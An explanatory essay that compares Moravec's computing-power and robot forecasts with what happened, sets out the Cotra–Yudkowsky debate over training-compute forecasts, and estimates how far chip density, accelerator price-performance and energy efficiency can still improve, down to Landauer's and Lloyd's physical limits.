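*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* is an unsigned set of notes from May 1976 that survives in McCarthy's computer files and is presumably his. The notes express doubt that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and dispute Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. By Moravec's own figures, vision takes 1,000 operations per image at 160 seconds each, so a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, just under two days. The notes argue that Moravec had already used several times that much computer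 time, so if speed were the only thing missing, he should have been able to show a program that saw properly but slowly.

This is a strong argument against the claim that the methods already existed, but a weaker one against the claim that slow machines stop people from finding them. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec explained that he often had to process tens of images to tell whether a change to his program had helped. At two days an image, testing one change would take weeks or months. The notes allow for something like this, since they also say that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's millionfold increase.

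In *Ripples and Puddles* (2000), Moravec granted that it could seem plausible that hardware was sufficient for reasoning, but he called the idea preposterous for sensing, because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. Nobody has since produced anything close to human-level vision or reasoning on a 1-MIPS computer, so McCarthy's claim about what such a machine could do with perfect programs remains unproved.

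### The forecasts by date

Moravec made hardware forecasts for more than twenty years, and in that time he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second.

| Made | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | A project on the scale of Apollo could reach 10^12 in about ten years | Nobody tried |
| 1976, 1978 | $1 million would buy human-equivalent computing in ten years | Too high by a factor of thousands |
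| Late 1970s | A supercomputer could reach 10^12 in about 20 years | Right, by 1997 |
| 1988 | 10^13 in a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 | Right, by 2004 |
| 1988 | 10^13 in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Right for graphics cards, in 2017 |
| 1998 | 10^14 in the largest supercomputers within about ten years | Right, in 2005 |
| 1998 | 10^14 in cheap machines in the 2020s | Depends on the measure |

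The 1974 plan was to connect a million microprocessors for a few billion dollars. By the mid-1980s a workstation with about 1 MIPS cost $10,000, so a million of them would have cost $10 billion, which was more than the plan's estimate but not absurdly more.

The 1976 forecast was much worse. Moravec expected computing to become a hundred times cheaper in five years, as pocket calculators had, and another ten times cheaper in the five after that. He also overestimated what $1,000 could already buy. He thought it bought a machine only somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, but his 1998 paper dates the $1,000 computer with 1 MIPS to 1990. In the mid-1980s, $1 million bought about 100 MIPS instead of the several hundred thousand he had forecast.

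Moravec's account of his own record is not quite reliable. In 2004 he recalled that by the end of the 1970s he had moved to a forecast of 20 years, but in the 1978 version of his essay he still thought the gap could close in ten.

### What *Mind Children* predicted

Accounts of the 1988 forecast also differ. In *Mind children*, Moravec (1988) forecast that, if the trend continued, a supercomputer costing $10 million would have powerful enough hardware for human-level AI before 2010, and a personal computer costing $1,000 would match it by 2030. In 2004 he recalled the forecast as 10^13 operations per second in a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030. In Yudkowsky's 2021 dialogue, a fictional Moravec of 1988 predicts human-level AI in about 2010.

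Over the 20 years between these dates, the price falls by a factor of 10,000, or by half every 18 months. At that rate the same power would cost $10,000 in 2025, so the 2004 version gives a different point on the same curve. The 2010 date for AI is a misreading. The book's description, as the Social Science Research Council reproduces it, puts human equivalence "within forty years", or by 2028, and includes perceiving and acting in the world as well as reasoning.

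The supercomputer Moravec forecast arrived early. In 2004, Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million and measured more than 10^13 operations per second. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10^14 the following year.

### Has a $1,000 machine matched the target?

Whether Moravec's forecast was accurate depends on whether one counts instructions or floating-point operations. In 2017 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the GTX 1080 Ti, that performed 1.1 × 10^13 floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s) on 32-bit numbers, for $699. In 2020 its RTX 3080, at the same price, reached about 1.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s on 16-bit matrix arithmetic. The RTX 5090 of 2025 reached 10^14 FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers for $1,999, about $1,000 in the 1997 dollars that Moravec used. Measured in floating-point operations, his forecast was right, or slightly cautious, though these prices leave out the rest of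 the computer.

Measured in MIPS, Moravec's forecast still looks too optimistic. The long-term price series gave a rough estimate for 2026 of 3 million to 10 million MIPS per $1,000, which is 10 to 33 times less than the 100 million he specified. The eight-core laptop, at 80,000 MIPS, falls short by a factor of 1,250.

MIPS and FLOP/s lead to such different answers because they measure different kinds of work. A MIPS rating is for a processor that can run any program, including one that keeps branching and fetching data from unpredictable places. A graphics card reaches its FLOP/s rating only when thousands of small processors do the same arithmetic on neatly arranged numbers. Moravec knew that a machine could be far faster at specialised work than at general work. He credited Deep Blue with 3 million MIPS at chess but only about 1,000 MIPS at anything else.

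FLOP/s is the fairer measure if neural networks are the route to machine intelligence, because they consist mostly of arithmetic that graphics cards do well. Moravec did not expect specialised chips to matter this much. When Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, suggested in the 1998 commentary that such chips might be important, Moravec agreed that graphics hardware was a good example but thought the advantage might not last. He noted that modem makers were already replacing special circuits with software.

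None of these cards comes close on memory. The RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes, about a 3,000th of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

### The robots

Moravec expected intelligence to come from robots, whose abilities would grow in roughly the order in which animals evolved theirs. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he set out four generations of "universal" robots, each lasting a decade. In 1999 he described the same generations but raised the computing power for each, and dated only the first (2010) and the last (2040).

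| Generation | New ability | 1994 dates | MIPS in 1994 | MIPS in 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reptile | Moves, sees and handles objects under a fixed program | 2000–2010 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Small mammal | Learns from reward and punishment | 2010–2020 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| Monkey | Rehearses actions in a simulation of the world | 2020–2030 | 1 million | 5 million |
| Human | Reasons about the simulation | 2030–2040 | 30 million | 100 million |

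Moravec's forecasts for robots failed even when computers became as powerful as he expected. According to a reader's review, he promised a general-purpose home robot within ten years in *Mind Children*. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected a thousandfold increase in computer power within a decade to make reptile-like senses and movement possible. High-end desktop computers reached 1,000 MIPS by 1999, a thousand times what AI programs had used in 1990, but the robots he expected did not appear. He then expected that by 2010 person-sized machines could dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage.

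Moravec was right that small vacuum cleaners would come first. iRobot launched the Roomba in 2002, though early models wandered almost at random, whereas he had imagined them learning their way around the house. No universal robot was on sale in 2010. In the long-term price series, $1,000 bought about 630,000 MIPS in 2014. That figure had grown 77% a year since 2000, so $1,000 would have bought roughly 60,000 MIPS in 2010, over ten times what he thought a lizard-like robot needed.

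In 1999 Moravec said it would count against his thesis if robots still lacked a skill once they had enough computing power to match the whole brain. The 2010 case is a smaller version of this test, and the result was bad for his thesis. Either a lizard's abilities take far more computing than he estimated, or robots also needed better methods and more data. A shortage of MIPS cannot be the whole explanation, because the extra hardware was available to anyone who wanted it.

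Robots have since improved a great deal. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested general-purpose language models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

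Moravec's commercial standard was stricter. He had seen customers reject robots that worked perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, and he concluded that a robot had to run for six months without a serious problem. A success rate of 96% means one failure in 25 attempts. A failed grasp may do no harm, so this rate is not directly comparable with his standard, but it gives little reason to think that a robot could be left alone for six months. On his 1994 schedule, robots should now be partway through the monkey generation.

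### Reasoning arrived before the robots

Moravec's 1998 paper compares human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic lies in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. This picture has held up better than his schedule for robots. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems (Scott Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, October 2026). In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (October 2026) report that GPT-6 Astra got 49 of 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics right, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day.

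Models acquired these abilities in a way that Moravec did not expect. He predicted that conventional AI research would keep improving reasoning programs while robots developed, and that the programs would eventually be superhuman. But he thought they would work only on small amounts of tidy information until robots could supply them with a model of the world, and *Mind Children* treated mobility as the critical factor. Language models instead learned a great deal about the world from text.

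The accuracy of Moravec's forecasts of general intelligence depends on which of his dates is used. In the 1998 commentary he hoped for AI "around 2020", which was too early, since the best language model at that time, GPT-3, wrote fluent text but reasoned poorly. The 40-year forecast in *Mind Children* runs to 2028, and in 1999 he gave 2040 as the date for a freely moving machine with human intellect. Machines already exceed most people at many kinds of intellectual work but remain clumsy at physical work, so his full goal is unmet, though the later dates are still possible. That is a respectable record for forecasts made 27 and 38 years ago, and much better than his record on robots, which he expected to produce the intelligence.

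### Training costs more than running

Moravec's target of 10^14 operations per second is for running a finished program, not for training one. Take a model with 100 billion parameters. Producing one token takes two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP, so a machine that met Moravec's target could produce up to 500 tokens a second if its memory kept up. Under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, training takes

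6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP

The same machine would need 380 years for that.

Moravec partly accounted for training by suggesting that factories would train robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, and then copy the results into every robot. At 10^17 FLOP/s, such a supercomputer would train the model above in 139 days, a realistic length for a training run. But the largest runs of 2024 used about 10^26 FLOP, which would have taken this supercomputer more than 30 years. His forecast date also depended only on the price of the machine that runs the program.

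A comparison with human learning gives a similar result. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a brain that does 10^14 operations per second does about 10^23 in that time. Training GPT-3 took roughly as many operations, but it was far less capable than a 30-year-old. Either Moravec's figure for the brain is too low, or the networks of 2020 learned much less from each operation than a brain does. Evolution may also have built into brains some of what a network has to learn in training.

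Moravec also missed that a company that trains a model once can run thousands of copies, so it does not have to justify a supercomputer by the work of a single artificial person. He argued that AI would have to wait for machines costing about $1,000, because nobody would tie up a $20 million supercomputer to imitate one person when millions of people were available. When David Villa asked in the 1998 commentary why governments would not spend the money anyway, Moravec replied that too few people thought AI plausible or important enough. Developers now spend billions of dollars on hardware instead of waiting for its price to fall.

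### Cotra's forecast from training compute

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, based a forecast on the cost of training instead of the cost of running. She wanted to date "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The method has three steps:

1. Guess how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra used several "biological anchors". The lowest was the computing that a brain does while a person grows up, and the highest, at over 10^40 operations, was all the computing done by animal nervous systems during evolution. Between them were neural networks about the size of a brain.
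2. Estimate how fast the available training compute grows, from spending and from price-performance, and how fast better methods reduce the amount needed.
3. Find the year in which some developer can afford the training, and average over the anchors according to how plausible each one is.

If a developer can now afford C operations, the system needs R, and "effective compute" (computing multiplied by the gain from better methods) grows by a factor g each year, the wait in years is

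ln(R/C) / ln g

The anchors based on neural networks also depend on how long a system has to act before anyone can tell whether it has done well. Each training example needs little computing if this takes seconds, but an enormous amount if it takes years.

According to Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, the report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

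### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky responded in 2021 that this repeated Moravec's mistake. The arrival of AI depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Moravec could extrapolate the available computing, but he knew little about the second factor and almost nothing about the third, so he could not have predicted the date even with a perfect forecast of hardware. Yudkowsky argued that Cotra's figures might likewise describe a design that nobody would end up using.

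He also cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that people always predict that AI is 30 years away. Cotra's median forecast of 2052 fits it almost exactly, but Moravec's forecasts ranged from ten years ahead in 1976 to about 40 in 1988 and 1999.

Cotra had partly anticipated the main objection in her report. She argued that by the time developers can afford one known route to transformative AI, somebody will probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. Her estimate then works as a loose upper limit on the date, even if the design turns out to be different. Yudkowsky answered that this assumes the known route works. He suspected that a GPT-style network scaled up to the size Cotra had in mind would level off at about the ability he expected of GPT-4.

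Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which counts against his suspicion. The evidence isn't decisive, because developers also changed the training and let models reason at length before answering. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that neither change amounts to the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected, and that progress has mostly stayed smooth and measurable, as Cotra assumed.

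Yudkowsky was nevertheless closer on the date. He had argued that AI would come well before 2050, because either existing methods would succeed early or people would find better ones. Human-level AI in the 2050s now looks late, largely because Cotra underestimated how quickly better methods would reduce the computing needed. She assumed a 1.3-fold gain a year and, by her own account, had done very little research on this. Later measurements put the gain at threefold a year. Effective compute as a whole grew 10.7-fold a year, whereas Cotra, and later Tom Davidson in his own model, had assumed 3.6-fold. A 10^12-fold increase takes 22 years at the assumed rate and 12 at the measured one. When John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its estimate for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

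The evidence so far supports Cotra's choice to forecast training compute. It also supports Yudkowsky's warning about dates, since an error in one poorly known quantity moved the result by more than a decade.

The same measurements are relevant to the older dispute between Moravec and McCarthy. More computing contributed a factor of 3.6 to the 10.7-fold yearly growth, and better methods contributed a factor of 3. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 54% of the growth and ideas for 46%, although researchers need hardware to test their ideas. If price-performance improved by 32% a year, it explains only a small part of the growth in computing, and the remaining factor of 2.7 came from larger budgets and longer training runs, which Moravec's cost curve leaves out.

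## How much further chips can improve

If chips stopped improving, computing power could grow only as fast as companies built more of them. Improvement has already slowed by several measures, although AI accelerators have kept getting faster.

### Signs of a slowdown

In *What's next for computing?* (2026), Koomey concludes that Moore's law is "definitely slowing". His graph shows the number of transistors on processor chips from 1975 to 2025, with one straight line fitted to the data and another showing a doubling every two years. The data come from a public database of processors and GPUs that he built with researchers at MIT, who released it in November 2026 (Koomey, *MIT processor database just released*, 2026).

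A line fitted to fifty years of data gives an average rate, so it can show that chips fell behind Moore's forecast but not when. The average is also insensitive. If the doubling time had been 25 months instead of 24, chips would have doubled 24 times since 1975 instead of 25, and the line would end only a factor of two too low.

The density of logic circuits grew 50% a year from 1998 to 2010, doubling every 20 or 21 months, and has grown more slowly since, according to a Wccftech report on a roadmap from the Belgian chip research centre imec. *Moore's law*, an encyclopedia article, also dates the slowdown to about 2010.

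Nvidia's accelerators fit this pattern. The P100 of 2016 had 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres. Each of the two pieces of silicon in the B200 of 2024 has 104 billion on at most about 858 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once. Transistor density therefore rose by a factor of 4.8 to 6.8 in eight years, doubling every 2.9 to 3.5 years.

Shrinking has slowed more for on-chip memory than for logic. Processors keep the data they need soonest in static memory (SRAM), which usually takes six transistors per bit. TSMC's SRAM cell took up 0.021 square micrometres in its 5-nanometre generation of 2020 and was the same size in the main version of its 3-nanometre generation three years later. This makes it harder to get round the memory wall by putting more memory on the processor chip.

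Transistors are also getting cheaper much more slowly. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, and has 13.6 times as many transistors. The price per transistor therefore fell by a factor of only 2.5 in nine years, or by half every seven years. In Moore's figures up to 2003, it halved every 19 months. The comparison is rough because the GB300's price includes Nvidia's margin and much more memory, so the cost of making a transistor may have fallen further. Performance per dollar rose about 37-fold over the same period. Cheaper transistors account for a factor of 2.5, and more operations per transistor account for the remaining factor of 15.

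### Why Moore's law can be both dead and alive

Digital Trends' *The death of Moore's Law is finally starting to stink* reports that Nvidia's chief executive declared the law dead in 2022 and that Intel's chief executive claimed the opposite a few days later, but the two were measuring different things.

When Jensen Huang of Nvidia defended the prices of new graphics cards, he meant that buyers could no longer expect twice the performance for the same money every year and a half. The slow fall in the price per transistor supports his claim, though Nvidia also sets some of the prices. Pat Gelsinger, then at Intel, was counting transistors in a package, which can hold several chips. He expected the number to grow from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030, doubling every 29 months. Nvidia's B200, with 208 billion transistors in 2024, was slightly ahead of that schedule.

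An earlier Intel chief executive, Brian Krzanich, defended a slower pace by pointing out that Moore himself had lengthened the doubling time in 1975. Krzanich was right about the history, but his defence is an example of the looseness that Mollick criticised.

### The next kinds of transistor

Since shrinking transistors no longer allows lower voltages, manufacturers have changed their shape to control leakage. The gate used to lie flat on top of the channel. In the 2010s manufacturers moved to fins, channels that stand up from the silicon so that the gate covers three sides. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a chip with the H100's 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts if they leaked as much as flat ones, but only about a hundredth of a watt if they leaked as little as good fins.

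The next step, a gate on all four sides of the channel, arrived with the 2-nanometre generation, which went into volume production in 2025, according to *Imec reworks forksheet to ease GAA manufacturability* (van Gerven, 2025). After that, imec plans to stack transistors. Ordinary logic uses two complementary types, n and p, which sit side by side. Putting one on top of the other saves area without making either smaller.

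The name of a chip generation no longer corresponds to a measured size. The "A14" generation is nominally 1.4 nanometres, but its gate pitch (the distance from one gate to the next) is about 45 nanometres. The table follows imec's 2026 roadmap, as 凤凰网's *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes it.

| Generation | Expected date | Gate pitch | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
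| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | |
| A10 | about 2030 | 42 nm | Pitch almost stops shrinking |
| A7 | about 2033 | | Stacked transistors, as planned in mid-2026 |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | | Stacked transistors, as planned in November 2026 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | Shorter cells |

The roadmap reduces the gate pitch by 13% in ten years. Between 1961 and 1975, line widths fell by 80%. As TechNews' *imec 公布製程藍圖* (2026) explains, imec now looks for gains elsewhere: in smaller cells, in stacking, and in better power delivery and cooling. A cell is a small block of transistors that performs one logical function. From A5 to A3, its height is due to fall from about 64 nanometres to 50. If the pitch stays at 42 nanometres until A5, density rises by a factor of

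(64/50) × (42/39) = 1.38

in two to three years, which means doubling every four to six and a half years.

The wires that supply a cell's power take up part of its height. Manufacturers can move these wires to the back of the chip, leaving the front for signals, and imec treats this move as a precondition for stacking. Intel already sells processors with power wiring on the back, so this step is further along than stacking.

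Stacking transistors is proving difficult. Making a transistor involves high temperatures, and building a second layer exposes the first to them again, according to a post on the chip industry forum SemiWiki. The post, discussing an earlier imec roadmap, put stacked transistors at about 2031. By mid-2026 imec's date was 2033, and in November its chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, said 2036. No manufacturer has announced a date for mass production. Samsung has also delayed a less radical step, its 1.4-nanometre generation, to 2029, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung Foundry updates process roadmap to move 1.4nm node to 2029*.

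The other way to get more transistors is to put several chips in one package. This can reduce waste, because a defect then ruins a smaller piece of silicon. If half of all large chips work and defects fall at random, about 71% of chips half the size will work. Wccftech adds that such packages have made it less urgent to move to each new generation. But the designers of the B200 joined two pieces that were each close to the maximum size, which doubled the silicon in the package rather than saving any.

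### Prototypes and products

In June 2026 IBM showed a prototype chip with two layers of transistors, a design it calls a nanostack. *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that it fits almost 100 billion transistors on a fingernail-sized chip, nearly twice the density of IBM's 2-nanometre prototype of 2021, with up to 70% better energy efficiency. IBM makes it by bonding two wafers together. *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (Chen, 2026) reports that IBM says this opens the way to at least another decade of scaling.

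IBM hopes for production within five years, which would be well ahead of imec's date for stacked transistors. The precedent is encouraging, since the industry's 2-nanometre generation reached volume production four years after IBM's earlier prototype. But IBM's engineers still have to deal with thermal noise and work out how to fit the chips into existing systems. Even if they succeed on time, density is taking more than five years to double, because the new prototype came five years after the earlier one and is less than twice as dense.

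Other materials are further off. In June 2026 imec, TSMC and the equipment maker ASML used standard production tools to make transistors from sheets of material a few atoms thick, at a pitch of 50 nanometres. *Post-silicon era gets closer* (James, 2026) reports that 94% of them worked. This is impressive for a laboratory, but a chip needs all or nearly all its transistors to work. At 94%, only one in 500 circuits with a hundred transistors would have no faults. In the simple yield model used earlier for Moore's argument, the cost per component would be lowest on a chip with 16 components, about the same number as for silicon in the early 1960s.

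Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro phone chip uses a different kind of stacking, with blocks of logic folded over one another. 凤凰网 reports that the chip's transistor density rose 53.5%, to 238 million per square millimetre. Its transistors are not stacked in pairs, so the chip is not evidence that imec's design is ready.

### Price-performance of accelerators

Accelerators have improved faster than their transistors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025. Their speed on 16-bit numbers grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years, while launch prices rose 15% a year. The speeds are peak figures from specifications, which real programs rarely reach, and the price trend covers only the roughly two-thirds of GPUs whose prices could be found.

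| Quantity | Del Sozzo and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, 16-bit numbers | 62% a year | 36% a year |
| Speed, 32-bit numbers | 51% a year | 28% a year |
| Speed per dollar, 16-bit | 41% a year | 30% a year |
| Speed per dollar, 32-bit | 31% a year | 30% a year |

Epoch AI's estimates cover 170 devices of many kinds, whereas Del Sozzo and colleagues chose the chips that most AI developers use. In 2017, Nvidia introduced Tensor Cores, which are circuits for multiplying small arrays of numbers. Epoch AI treats these as a separate series, but Del Sozzo and colleagues combine them with the older circuits because both compete for the same space on the chip.

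Del Sozzo and colleagues find that hardware for 16-bit numbers and then Tensor Cores raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. Including that gain in the growth rate is right for measuring what buyers gained, but it makes the past a worse guide to the future. At 41% a year, speed per dollar grows about 470-fold in 18 years. Without the tenfold gain, it would have grown about 47-fold, or 24% a year, doubling every three years or slightly more instead of every two.

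Memory has improved much less per dollar. Across all the GPUs, capacity per dollar grew 9% a year and bandwidth per dollar only 8%, so bandwidth per dollar doubled about every nine years. Generating text for a few users depends mainly on bandwidth, so its price-performance has improved much more slowly than FLOP/s per dollar.

### Where a thousandfold gain came from

In 2024 Nvidia presented a thousandfold gain in computing speed over eight years, from 19 × 10^12 FLOP/s for the P100 to 20,000 × 10^12 for the B200. People call this trend Huang's law. Del Sozzo and colleagues object that the comparison mixes number formats, since the P100's figure is for 16-bit numbers and the B200's is for 4-bit ones. The B200's figure also applies only when the chip can skip half the multiplications because one of the numbers is zero.

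We can split the gain into factors, as Moore did in 1975 with the growth in components. The last factor is what remains after dividing the gain by the others, and it includes the effect of somewhat faster clocks.

| Source of gain, P100 to B200 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers (16 bits to 4) | 4 | 2.0 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 |
| Two pieces of silicon in one package | 2 | 1.0 |
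| More transistors on each piece | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| More arithmetic per transistor | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| Total | about 1,050 | 10.0 |

More transistors on each piece, the part closest to Moore's law, contributed fewer than three of the ten doublings.

Shorter numbers cannot contribute much more. A number needs at least one bit, so four-bit numbers can be halved only twice more, and a one-bit number can take only two values. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it implausible that number formats will keep shrinking. Skipping zeros is also close to a one-time gain. It works only if at least two numbers in every group of four are zero, and developers have to arrange this when they prepare the network.

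Designers can put four or eight pieces of silicon in a package, and probably will. But the silicon and power needed rise with the number of pieces, so a larger package is faster but doesn't make each calculation much cheaper. In a count of the world's computing power, it is better to treat the extra pieces as extra chips.

Specialised circuits can still be improved somewhat. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it completes in a clock step, while a bare 16-bit multiplier needs about 4,800. If a third of the chip does this arithmetic, that third uses about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers alone would. Designers cannot remove all of that overhead, because the multipliers need control circuits and nearby memory. Nvidia has already made a one-time gain in space by removing circuits for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific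 simulations need but AI does not. In 2025 AMD's best accelerator was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's on 64-bit arithmetic.

Density is the remaining source of improvement. If density alone kept growing as fast as it did from the P100 to the B200, the speed of a piece of silicon would rise by 22% to 27% a year, less than half the historical 62%. If density followed imec's roadmap for the late 2030s, speed would rise by 11% to 17% a year.

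### Energy efficiency

Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit operations per joule grew 55% a year for the best Nvidia GPU of each year from 2007 to 2025. This is a doubling every 1.57 years, the same as Koomey's long-term rate, but recent growth has again been slower than the average. Power also rose, from 171 watts for the first GPU in their data to 1,100 watts for the B300.

The latest chips have improved more slowly than this. The H100 of 2022 does about 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. The B300 of 2025 does 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. If its 16-bit speed is half that, it does about 2.0 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, 45% more than the H100 three years earlier. At that rate, efficiency doubles every five and a half years. The B300 gains much more on 4-bit numbers, so developers who can use them benefit most.

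The energy efficiency of supercomputers has grown at an intermediate rate. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the most efficient machine did 4.5 × 10^9 operations per joule in late 2013 and 65 × 10^9 in 2023, which is a doubling every 2.6 years. Much of this gain came from the switch to GPUs. The last few lists in the study showed no significant improvement.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that conventional chips are close to a floor of about 100 femtojoules (10^−13 joules) per operation. This cannot be right for short numbers, because the B300 uses about 79 femtojoules per 4-bit operation (it does 14 × 10^15 of them per second on 1,100 watts). The paper cites Ho and colleagues for the floor, but their central estimate is about 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation.

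### The Landauer limit

Landauer's principle, which Carlsmith used to set a maximum for the brain, applies to any circuit that discards information. When a circuit erases a bit, two possible earlier states lead to the same later one. The information about which it was cannot vanish from the physical world, so it ends up in the surroundings as heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer calculated the least heat this can release:

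k_B · T · ln 2 = 1.38 × 10^−23 × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10^−21 joules

at room temperature, or 300 kelvins. Cooling the chip lowers the limit, but the refrigerator then uses at least as much energy as the chip saves.

An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for each 16-bit operation, or 250 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. But each operation erases many bits. If about a tenth of a multiplier's 4,800 transistors switch and each erases one bit, the minimum energy for an operation is 480 times the one-bit limit, and the H100 uses about 500,000 times that minimum.

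### A practical limit for silicon

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how close ordinary silicon chips can get. They made three adjustments to Landauer's figure. A transistor that stored a bit with only the minimum energy would make constant errors, so they allowed between 3 × 10^−20 and 10^−18 joules per switch. (They print Landauer's figure as 4 × 10^−21, leaving out the factor of ln 2, but the slip is tiny beside that range.) They allowed between 30 and 3,000 switches for each 4-bit operation. And they added the energy needed to charge the wires:

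energy = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

With the middle value of each range on a logarithmic scale, the transistors use

1.7 × 10^−19 × 300 = 5 × 10^−17 joules

and the wires use

6.3 × 10^−11 × 49 × 10^−9 × 300 × 0.245² = 5.5 × 10^−17 joules

so wires matter as much as transistors. Drawing values at random from all the ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, about half what the middle values imply, because one expensive part is enough to make the total high.

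To compare this with the H100, they divided by 16, because the number of steps in simple multiplication grows with the square of the number of digits.

| | 16-bit operations per joule | Compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 × 10^12 | 1 |
| B300 (2025) | about 2.0 × 10^12 | 1.45 |
| Practical limit for silicon | 2.9 × 10^14 | about 200 |
| Landauer limit, 480 bits erased per operation | 7 × 10^17 | about 500,000 |

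The practical limit is uncertain by about a factor of five either way, so the possible improvement over the H100 is roughly 40-fold to 1,000-fold. A 200-fold improvement takes 7.7 doublings. Starting from 2022, chips would reach it in about 2037 if efficiency doubled every two years, in 2043 if it doubled every 2.7 years, and in 2065 at the recent rate for 16-bit numbers.

Voltage is one of the hardest parts of the estimate. Wire energy is proportional to the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.2 would cut it by a factor of 12. Researchers have found 0.2 volts to be the most efficient level for some circuits, and transistors could in theory switch at 0.036 volts. But they switch more slowly at low voltages, and according to one source that Ho and colleagues cite, practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

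The estimate is also optimistic about memory, because it counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits. According to the same paper, a 16-bit operation takes about 150 femtojoules, while reading one bit from outside memory takes about 5,000. Reading a 16-bit number therefore uses more than 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic. A chip that constantly has to fetch new numbers from outside memory would remain far below the limit, however good its transistors were.

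Energy also limits price-performance. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and five years of electricity for it at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour cost about $3,000. If the chip were free, computing would be only 11 times cheaper. With a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency as well, it would be about 2,200 times cheaper than on an H100, which is the limit for ordinary silicon unless electricity gets cheaper.

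### Reversible computing

Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information. A reversible computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so it does not have to erase anything. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that any computation can be done reversibly by saving the intermediate results, copying the answer and then undoing the steps.

Such a machine would also have to recover the energy stored in its transistors and wires. An ordinary chip charges a wire suddenly and then discharges it, losing nearly all the energy as heat. If the voltage instead rises slowly, over a time t much longer than the circuit's natural delay R · C, the heat is about

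(R · C / t) · C · V²

where R is the resistance and C the capacitance. Taking ten times as long loses a tenth of the energy, so there is no fixed minimum.

Saving this energy slows the chip down. If it runs ten times slower, the same work takes ten chips instead of one. At the 2023 prices above, the nine extra chips would add $270,000 of hardware to save about $2,700 of electricity. Reversible computing makes economic sense only if chips become very cheap compared with energy, or designers find a way to recover energy without slowing chips down so much. Ho and colleagues left it out of their estimate because it would require substantially redesigned chips.

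### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd asked how fast a computer could be if engineering were no obstacle. Quantum mechanics limits how quickly a system with energy E can change from one distinguishable state to another, which gives a maximum of

operations per second = 2E / (π · ħ)

where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is 1.05 × 10^−34 joule-seconds. One kilogram of matter contains mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules, so a one-kilogram computer could do at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second. The energy has to be present but need not be used up, which is why Landauer's limit does not apply to it directly.

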